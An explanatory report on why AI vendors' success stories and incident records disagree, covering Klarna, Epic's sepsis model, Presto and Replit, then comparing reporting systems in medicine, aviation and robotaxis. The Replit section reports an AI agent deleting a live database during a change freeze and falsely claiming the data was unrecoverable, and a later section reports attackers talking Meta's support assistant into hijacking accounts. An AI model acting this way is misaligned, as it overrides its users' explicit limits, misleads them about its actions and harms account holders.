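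The figure of 700 is an estimate of work, and it is hard to reconstruct. Twig's *What Klarna's AI Did in 30 Days* reports that resolving a problem took 11 minutes before the assistant and under two minutes with it. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 2,600 people a month, working 160 hours each. Klarna may have reached its lower figure by assuming that agents handle several chats at once, or that the assistant got the easier ones.

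In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting freelance agents, and Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a human.

Klarna appears to have kept its AI assistant rather than replacing it with people. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the new recruits were meant to replace a few thousand human agents Klarna already outsourced work to. Outsource Accelerator reported at the time that the assistant still handled about two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. A spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from the freelance recruits, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left.

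The 2024 announcement covered a single month, and its average satisfaction score could hide poor service for customers with complicated problems. Siemiatkowski's remarks are just as hard to check because they didn't include a measure of quality. Twig reports that by the third quarter of 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. Twig sells a similar product, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that Klarna expanded its use of AI after the supposed retreat.

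Poor customer service is closer to underperformance than to harm, so an incident database could reasonably exclude it. Lost jobs would be a stronger reason to list Klarna.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a medical-records software company, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high.

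Epic's success stories report fewer deaths. *Reducing Sepsis Mortality by 18% Using Machine Learning*, published by Epic, says that North Oaks Health System also gave patients antibiotics 30 minutes sooner. Epic (2019) reports that Lee Health, in Florida, had reduced mortality by 20% since 2015 by treating sepsis earlier, with the help of a predictive model. But Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Unless Lee Health had an early version or a different model, something else must explain the improvement in the first years.

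Epic also published figures of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's accuracy, measured as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 hospitalisations at their own institution and found an AUC of 0.63. The AIID lists the result as Incident 123, with six reports that include Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) but raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. About 6,900 hospitalisations therefore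 had alerts, and only 843 of those were sepsis cases, so roughly seven in eight were false alarms.

Epic replied that Michigan had not done the tuning the model requires and had set a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more cases of sepsis. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

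A better explanation is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

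The model's measured accuracy also depends on when the predictions are made. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in a 2024 study, its accuracy was 87% when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. The researchers think the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions, and the original version did use antibiotics as a predictor. Such an alarm can look accurate over a whole stay but give doctors little warning. The University of Michigan (2024) concluded that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment.

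The Epic sepsis model also performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can tune it to their own patients, and Epic trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. This time, Epic's figures and the independent ones largely agree:

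| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.47–0.83 across several studies |
| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the range for several studies, and Wong and colleagues' study of 227,091 hospital visits gives the independent results for the second version. The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, but with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

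Even the 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases the model would catch. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version for live predictions, but more than 100 still used the original.

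The success stories may still be true, since a hospital can save lives with a mediocre alarm if it also improves treatment. But the alarm probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Suppose North Oaks' model flagged a third of sepsis patients, as Michigan's did, and those patients were as likely to die as the rest. To reduce all sepsis deaths by 18% through the alarm alone, the hospital would have had to cut deaths among the flagged patients by about 55%.

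In a later account, Ochsner (2024), a health system in Louisiana, attributes 112 additional lives saved in 2023 to a programme that combined Epic's model with remote nursing support. The figure covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show how many of those patients would have died without the model.

### Presto's drive-through system

Presto sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system meant to take drive-through orders automatically. In investor presentations from January 2022 to January 2023, the company reported "automated order completion" rates of 95–99% at its largest customer. It also claimed in five filings, from October 2022 to May 2023, that the system eliminated human order taking.

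The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (14 January 2025) found these statements false or misleading. Until September 2022, every system Presto had in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto then began installing its own technology at other customers' restaurants. Its software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software read back a confirmation. Workers entered every order in this version and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

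The high completion rates counted orders that needed no help from the restaurant's own staff. Several executives knew that investors would misunderstand these rates. In January 2023, one complained that the company was advertising its accuracy without disclosing that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its claims between October and December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. Gizmodo compared two versions of the company's description of Presto Voice. In August, Presto said the system took "over 95%" of orders without any human intervention. Four months later, it said "up to 95%" without intervention by restaurant staff. The change from "over" to "up to" also matters, because by December the average across restaurants using Presto's own technology was 85%, even when only help from restaurant staff counted as intervention.

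The system may still have been useful to restaurants. If employees no longer have to take orders, their manager benefits whether software or a worker in Manila enters them. Investors had more reason to care who entered the orders, because Presto had to pay those workers, and its costs would rise as it added restaurants. The SEC's order is about what Presto told investors, so it doesn't establish whether restaurants were satisfied.

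Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no fine after considering the company's poor finances. Presto (2025) announced that investors had bought its assets and would continue the business privately as Presto Phoenix.

A search for Presto in the AI Incident Database brings up similar cases but not Presto itself, although an entry may exist under different wording. One result, *Incident 1274*, is about a prankster who reportedly ordered 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's drive-through AI. Presto's case is harder to fit into an incident database because the alleged harm to investors came from what executives claimed about the AI.

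### Replit's coding agent

Replit's agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, it deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for software founders. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

SaaStr published its own account of what went wrong. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, including 11 times in capital letters. But the app used a single database for both testing and live data, and nothing prevented the agent from deleting it. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered.

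Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin praised the changes as "mega improvements" and that Replit confirmed a backup had restored the data.

On 21 October, Replit (2025) released a video about Lemkin as a successful customer. In the written version, Replit credits him with building seven applications in about 100 days and saving more than $200,000 a year. Lemkin calls the product the "most addictive application I've used in a decade". The story doesn't mention the deletion, which probably happened during those 100 days, since Lemkin had been using the agent for only nine days when it happened.

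Some of the story's claims also look weaker on a close reading. Replit counts seven applications "in production", but describes the seventh as still in development. The $200,000 saving is the amount SaaStr used to pay an agency to review conference speakers. That agency had already quit, so the saving is relative to hiring a replacement.

The incident records also contain omissions and errors. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* cites five news reports and notes that the agent's false claim delayed the recovery, but its description leaves out that Lemkin kept using Replit and found it valuable. In the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), AIM's AI-written explanation wrongly refers to "permanent data loss".

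Replit now gives customers separate development and live databases, each with its own way to restore data. This should prevent the same accident. But after the fixes, SaaStr warned that it still had no reliable way to stop an agent from changing code during a freeze, and it recommended using such tools for prototypes and less critical software.

### Why the accounts disagree

Two accounts of one deployment can conflict because they describe different outcomes, times or people, or because one of them is false. The Klarna and Epic cases each involve two of these reasons:

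| Deployment | What the success account describes | What the failure account describes | Main reasons they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Volume, speed and satisfaction in the first month | Service quality, as judged 15 months later | Outcome and time |
| Epic | Deaths at hospitals that improved | Sepsis cases flagged at Michigan | Outcome and people |
| Presto | Orders supposedly completed without people | Orders that people entered | A false claim |
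| Replit | Applications built and money saved | A deleted database | Outcome |

When the recorded outcomes differ, both accounts can be true. Lemkin lost a database for a few days and also built software that he valued. A company considering Replit's agent should expect similar benefits only if it can also tolerate or prevent similar accidents.

Differences in time are easier to resolve if both accounts are dated. The 2021 findings about Epic's model are a good reason to distrust the original version, but a hospital that uses the second version should look at the 2026 results first. For Klarna, the published figures don't show whether satisfaction was as high as the company claimed in February 2024 and fell later, or was lower from the start for customers whose problems the assistant couldn't solve.

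Accounts can also differ because they cover different people. A sepsis model that works well in a community hospital may do badly in a cancer centre, and averaging the two results would mislead both hospitals. This can't explain the Replit case, because Lemkin was the customer in both accounts.

Presto is the only one of the four cases in which a reader has to reject the success account. Outsiders could not have discovered that the account was false from restaurants' experience, because orders would have arrived correctly whether or not it was true. Discovering it took an investigator who could obtain internal messages. Ordinary incident reports would probably miss similar deceptions at other companies, so readers can't use one false claim among four cases to estimate how many catalog entries are false.

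### Whether anyone corrected the record

Presto corrected its claims, but only under investigation. Epic's stories about Lee Health and North Oaks are still online without a correction. Their mortality claims may not need one, but a hospital executive who reads the stories won't learn from them that independent researchers found the original model unreliable. Klarna's first-month figures may also have been accurate. Its chief executive's later remarks don't show that the figures were wrong, but they do change what a buyer should conclude from them.

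Replit's story is different because the company published it after the agent deleted Lemkin's database, yet the story doesn't mention the deletion. *Replit B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*, a list on another company's website, includes it alongside stories from other customers. Buyers who read only AIM's entry won't learn that Lemkin got the data back.

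## How did medicine, aviation and self-driving cars handle the same problem?

A drug company that publishes only its successful trials produces a record much like a vendor's success catalog. In medicine, however, that record can be checked against a fuller one, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those never published in a journal.

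### Antidepressant trials in the journals and in the FDA's files

Erick Turner and colleagues made this comparison for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The FDA's files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a matching article for each trial and compared its message with the FDA's own reading:

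| FDA's reading of the trial | Article conveyed a positive result | Article agreed that the result was not positive | No article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful, whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be successful. The articles also exaggerated the size of the drugs' effect by 32% overall and by up to 69% for a single drug.

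Unpublished trials explain only about half of the gap. If the journals had described all 51 published trials as the FDA did, 37 (73%) would have been positive. The rest of the rise, from 73% to 94%, came from the 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as a success, so a count of unpublished trials would have missed much of the bias.

Journals published 97% of positive trials and 39% of the others, so a positive trial was only about two and a half times as likely to be published. Vendors almost certainly favor successes much more strongly when they choose what to publish.

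The study couldn't determine whether companies had not submitted the articles, journals had rejected them, or both. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* later extended the sample to 105 trials, 52 of them negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of those 52, but ten of the articles turned the result positive by omitting or switching outcomes, and five more claimed in the abstract that the treatment worked. Someone who read only abstracts would have recognised just ten of the 52 as negative or questionable.

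### Registering a trial before it starts

The FDA's files cover only drugs that companies want to sell in the United States, and few doctors read them. In 2004, the editors of 11 medical journals announced a broader remedy in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Clinical Trial Registration*. They would consider a trial for publication only if its organisers had entered it in a free public register before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and exempted the earliest studies of a drug's toxicity and how the body processes it.

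Registration works because researchers must commit before they know the result. A company can still choose not to publish, but readers can see in the register that the trial has a completion date and no results. Researchers must also register the hypothesis, the target number of patients, and the primary outcome (the main measure of success), so readers can notice if an article emphasizes a different measure that happened to improve. A similar rule would make it harder for software vendors to publish only the metrics that improved, a practice GitLab's handbook allows.

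The editors expected sponsors to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors, but argued that public confidence would justify these drawbacks. They had unusual power because researchers badly want to publish in journals such as *The Lancet*. Nobody has comparable power over a software company, which can publish a success story on its own website.

Reporting improved afterwards. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials in the older group by the follow-up's count. Journals had exaggerated the older drugs' effect by 0.10 on a standard scale. They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05, when the true effect was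 0.24.

The worst remaining case was vilazodone. It had succeeded in two of the seven trials in the FDA's files, but journals had reported only two trials, both as successes. A hand count of the trials that Turner and colleagues list suggests that registration mattered. All 22 trials with a registry number led to an article, though the articles on two of them conflicted with the FDA's reading. None of the five unpublished vilazodone trials had a registry number. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies' attitudes to publishing may have changed at about the time they began registering trials.

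### How well companies and universities obey

A 2007 US law goes further than the editors and requires many trials to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the first 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 40.9% had reported on time, and 63.8% had reported at all.

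Commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government had. Organisations that ran many trials also did far better than those that ran few, which suggests that some results are missing because sponsors lacked staff or a routine for reporting, rather than because they wanted to hide bad news.

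Compliance is still poor. In an internal analysis, FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under the law. That is lower than the 36% of 2019, but the two analyses selected trials differently, so it may not be a real improvement. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

Weak enforcement is a likely cause. The law allows fines of up to $10,000, plus $10,000 a day if a sponsor ignores a formal notice for more than 30 days. But the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. The FDA sent further letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (2026).

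Europe's newer register has similar problems. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner describes the first 234 trials that had to post results under rules in force since 2022. Of these, 116 did so on time, 20 were late and 98 posted nothing of substance. The researchers also found 47 documents posted as results that omitted a primary outcome, the number of participants or both. Regulators had apparently not checked the files' contents.

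These are bad results, but it matters that anyone can calculate them. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* uses the American register to list overdue trials and rank their sponsors, because the FDA does not publish such a list. Nobody could do the same for a success catalog, because there is no public list of deployments to compare it with.

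### Why drug regulators don't calculate rates from reports

Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also collect reports of suspected reactions after a drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients send in many of these reports voluntarily, and most reactions go unreported.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir estimated how many reactions go unreported in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study found reactions through intensive monitoring, for example by following a group of patients closely, and then checked how many had reached the ordinary reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. For serious reactions, the median share that went unreported was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

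Underreporting varies too much to correct by multiplying every count by about 17, the factor implied by a 6% reporting rate. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported. At those two rates, 100 reports would represent about 560 and 5,000 reactions, respectively. An analyst who doesn't know where a particular drug falls in that range can't tell whether it is more dangerous than a rival with twice as many reports.

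The rate of reporting depends on the people reporting as well as on the drug. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A training course or a frightening news story could therefore raise the number of reports without any change in the drug.

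The FDA's adverse event database held about 32.8 million reports when the agency launched its new public dashboard in March 2026. The FDA still warns users that the reports can't establish how often a reaction occurs. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a further warning against using the data alone to track rates over time or compare products. People often use AI incident databases for both purposes.

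Regulators instead look for signals, which are patterns that justify an investigation but aren't proof of harm. For example, a new drug might show a signal if liver damage accounts for 5% of the reports about it but 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. Regulators can make this comparison without knowing how many patients take each drug, because a popular drug tends to attract more reports of every kind. The comparison can still mislead if recent news coverage of liver damage has prompted more people to report it.

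According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, staff then record the potential signal, publish it in a quarterly list and evaluate it. They may conclude that the drug doesn't carry the risk, or they may require a new warning, more data or the drug's withdrawal. The agency stresses that a drug's appearance on the list doesn't mean it caused the reaction. In the same way, a cluster of similar entries in an AI incident database could prompt someone to collect the missing data. But the volunteers who edit the AIID can't require companies to provide those data, as the FDA can with drug manufacturers.

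### How aviation gets pilots to confess

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

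The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report near misses. Few people want to report their own mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licence, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA cannot punish anyone in aviation. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

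The FAA also offers something in return. It generally may not use an ASRS report as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it will still waive the penalty, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
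- the person sent the report within ten days of the event, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. A pilot can't use a report to excuse a deliberate breach, but one who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake has a strong reason to describe exactly how it happened.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports, and its analysts can phone a reporter for details before removing identifying information. The resulting accounts include what the crew believed at each moment and why, details that AI incident records usually lack.

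Like the FDA, NASA warns against inferring how common a problem is from the number of reports about it. Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, and some groups report more readily than others, so the count gives only a minimum for how often the problem occurred.

The FAA's waiver may distort the sample. A pilot who thinks a controller saw the mistake gains more from the waiver than one who is confident nobody noticed. Mistakes that show up on radar could therefore be over-represented, even though unnoticed ones may be just as dangerous. A similar offer to AI companies would probably attract reports of incidents they expected to become public anyway.

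Aviation accident rates come from other data. US aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of every accident, and the board divides the number of accidents by flight hours or departures. The AIID has copied aviation's shared record of events, but it can't offer companies protection, compel them to report or count the hours their systems are in use.

### Self-driving cars: a list of crashes and a count of miles

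For self-driving cars, outsiders can divide harms by exposure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The version that took effect in June 2025 covers crashes in which the automated system was on within the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They report minor crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Companies that fail to report can be fined.

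The order requires companies to report crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light and killed a person in one of them. Another was an empty Waymo, so the crash is included in Waymo's data, although a stationary car could hardly have caused it. This makes the data somewhat unfair to the company, but it also prevents the company from deciding which crashes were its fault.

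NHTSA's data don't include miles driven, and the agency warns that its counts are not adjusted for how much each company drives. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, publishes its mileage by city on its website. Two peer-reviewed studies in *Traffic Injury Prevention* combined the two sources to compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* in 2024. Their second study, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles up to January of that year. Both studies included only miles driven without a human behind the wheel.

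| Miles | Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Any reported injury | 0.6 v 2.80 per million miles, about 80% lower | Not given here |
| 7.1 million | Reported to police | 2.1 v 4.68 per million miles, 55% lower | Not given here |
| 56.7 million | Vehicles colliding at an intersection, with an injury | 96% lower | 87–99% |
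| 56.7 million | Vehicles colliding at an intersection, with an airbag deployed | 91% lower | 76–98% |

In the larger study, Waymo's cars also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied. This breakdown is useful because a low overall crash rate could hide a new danger. For example, a car might avoid other vehicles well but often fail to see cyclists.

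### Objections to the Waymo comparison

Waymo employees wrote both studies, but the crash data comes from reports that Waymo must file with the government, and other researchers can recalculate the crash rates. Their authorship would be a serious problem if the crash records were private. The mileage comes from Waymo, but California's regulators also collect mileage from robotaxi companies, so a large exaggeration would be risky.

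Mandatory reports can be dishonest too. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, $500,000 for submitting a false report. Investigators could prove the omission because the car had recorded video.

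Critics also question which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with passenger vehicles in the same cities and on similar roads, mostly excluding motorways. But the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent car models. That comparison leaves out old cars but still includes drunk drivers. The ordinary mix of drivers is probably the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, though a sober passenger choosing between a Waymo and driving home might want a stricter one.

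The human figures are also incomplete, because drivers often settle small collisions without calling the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Kusano and colleagues raised the human injury rate to allow for this, since otherwise humans would look safer than they are compared with Waymo. Critics could object that the correction is too large. But without the 32% correction, the human rate in the first study would still be about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, down from 2.80, and Waymo's rate of 0.6 would be about two thirds lower.

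The studies provide much weaker evidence about deaths. The US had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. At that rate, a fleet would average about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles and have a roughly even chance of having none. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's supporters can reasonably reply that cars that cause far fewer serious crashes will probably kill fewer people too, but this inference could fail if a rare software fault caused unusually deadly crashes.

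### What general-purpose AI lacks

These records succeeded at different things because they had different ingredients:

| Record | What counts as an event | Known exposure | Why people report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registers | A trial, with or without results | Yes, all registered trials that are due | Journals' rules and the law |
| Drug reaction reports | A suspected reaction | Not in the database | Professional duty; legal duty for manufacturers |
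| ASRS | A safety problem or mistake | Not in the database | Confidentiality and waived penalties |
| Self-driving crash reports | A crash above a set threshold | Yes, where a company publishes its miles | A federal order |
| AI incident databases | An alleged harm or near miss | No | Mostly journalists' and volunteers' interest |

The hardest part for general-purpose AI is defining the event to count. It is easy to tell whether an airbag inflated, but clinicians who judged chatbots' replies to people in distress disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. A single definition for every chatbot, medical scribe and coding agent would be either too vague to apply consistently or too narrow to be useful. Events are much easier to define for some individual uses. A clinic can count the false statements that doctors find in a sample of AI-written notes, and a software company can count the times its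 agent deletes live data.

Measuring exposure is less of a technical problem. The company that runs an AI scribe knows how many appointments it transcribed last month, just as Waymo knows how many miles its cars drove. Waymo chooses to publish, perhaps because its figures are good, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so. A voluntary system could therefore produce rates only for the safest products, the same selection problem that success catalogs have.

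People who know about AI failures also lack the protection that pilots get for reporting, and in most cases, unlike robotaxi companies, they are not required to report. An engineer who reports a harmful mistake to the AIID gets no waiver from a regulator and may anger an employer. Laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents are still new and cover only some of them.

A harm rate for an AI scribe would mean little without a human benchmark. Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes, and a patient deciding whether to accept the scribe would need to know how often.

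## How can the two records be combined to estimate risk?

Few organisations choosing an AI system have anything like Waymo's crash reports and mileage to go on. They have vendors' success stories, incident records drawn mostly from the news, and whatever a vendor will tell them in private. Dividing incidents by catalog entries wouldn't give a harm rate, because the AIID's 1,460 incidents did not happen at the deployments behind Google's 1,302 entries. But each record can supply a different part of an estimate, in six steps:

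1. State the question.
2. List possible failures and safeguards.
3. Estimate exposure.
4. Bound the rate.
5. Look for data that would narrow the range.
6. Decide, or decline to estimate.

In this example, an invented bank is considering a customer-service agent that can refund fees and disputed payments without staff approval. The bank expects the agent to save $300,000 a year. All figures about the bank, its vendor and similar deployments are made up.

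### State the question

Mengesha and colleagues give a template for such questions called SORT, which stands for Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe. The bank could fill it in like this:

| Part | Meaning | The bank's version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Companies |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | Letting an AI agent issue refunds without staff approval |
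| Risk event | The harm to count | A serious incident: over $100,000 in wrongful refunds, or an outsider getting into customers' accounts |
| Timeframe | The period | The first year of use |

The full question is then how many of the companies that let an AI agent issue refunds without staff approval have a serious incident in the first year.

The subject is "companies" rather than "banks" because a narrower question might match no incidents. Mengesha and colleagues' software for searching the AIID also counts partial matches, such as a refund failure at an airline when the question is about banks. If partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the software warns that the question may be too specific. If either period being compared has fewer than three full matches, it gives no trend. Widening the subject brings in more cases, but they resemble the bank less.

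The bank's customers would ask a different question. Among customers who are owed a refund, how many does the agent turn away each year? An agent that refused nearly everyone would do very well on the bank's question but terribly on this one. The bank should write down both questions, which needn't take long. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that evaluating one question takes one to two hours.

### List possible failures and safeguards

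The bank next searches incident records for ways such an agent could go wrong. One of the closest cases in Allmendinger and colleagues' data is from April 2026, when hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses and reset the passwords. The victims included ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House account. A bank's agent that can change a customer's email address could be open to the same trick, even if no bank has reported it.

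*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specialised source, a registry of 487 records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents and similar autonomous systems. In 92 of them nobody attacked the system, and 87 of those caused real harm. The paper compares the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, all involving an attacker who hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A bank that relied on those tests alone would not learn whether its agent sometimes refunds the same payment twice.

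The number of records for each kind of failure is a poor guide to which kind deserves the most attention. Of the 487 records, 285 are disclosures or demonstrations by security researchers, and only five of those involved real harm. A flaw may have many records simply because one research group likes looking for it. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, which may have influenced what they collected.

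Incident records are less helpful about safeguards. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't reveal whether any safeguard worked. Success accounts can fill part of this gap, because companies like to describe the precautions they took:

| Possible failure | Documented case | Safeguard that another deployment used |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster talks the agent into something | Meta's support assistant | Two AI systems must agree before anyone trusts the answer |
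| The agent does damage without an attacker | Replit's deleted database | A person approves each output |
| Customers' data leaks | The EchoLeak flaw in Copilot | Software swaps real names and account numbers for fake ones |
| Unusual problems get poor service | Klarna's assistant | Customers can always reach a person |

The third column lists ideas to test, since none of these accounts proves that the safeguard prevented anything. For example, two AI systems might fall for the same lie.

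Success accounts also describe the conditions under which a practice worked. The companies in the Stanford study tended to let AI work without approval on high-volume tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse. Refunds are high-volume, but only some mistakes are easy to reverse. The bank can take back a wrongful refund that is still in the customer's account, but probably not one that a fraudster has already moved abroad.

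### Estimate exposure

The bank is estimating risk per company, so it needs to know how many companies have deployed an agent like this. Success catalogs give a minimum, because each listed company that really runs such an agent counts as one deployment. The bank goes through several vendors' catalogs, removes duplicates, planned deployments, and agents that can't issue refunds, and is left with 400 companies. The vendors also claim that 4,000 customers have bought the refund feature, but some may never have switched it on. The true number is probably between 400 and 4,000.

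Mengesha and colleagues sort such estimates into four tiers: direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, a range from experts, and no estimate. They give each result the confidence level of its weakest part. For self-driving cars, they took US crash counts directly from federal data (537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025) but had to piece together the mileage from industry figures (about 57 million and 187 million miles). Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, but they had only medium confidence in this result because of the mileage estimates. The bank's count of deployments is even less reliable than those estimates.

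The risk estimate also depends on how recently the agents were deployed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the usual delay between an event and its report, and uses it to correct recent counts. If half of the refund agents went live this autumn, some of their incidents are not yet public, and most of their first year is still to come. Counting them as if they had run for a full year would make the agents look safer than they are.

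### Bound the rate

The bank finds six serious incidents in the databases. To estimate how many happened, it divides six by the inclusion probability, which it puts between 5% and 50%. The low end is about the share of serious drug reactions that hospitals report. The high end is plausible because a loss of more than $100,000 may lead to a lawsuit or a police report. Six entries therefore represent between 12 and 120 incidents. Dividing by the number of deployments gives four extreme cases:

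| | 400 deployments | 4,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
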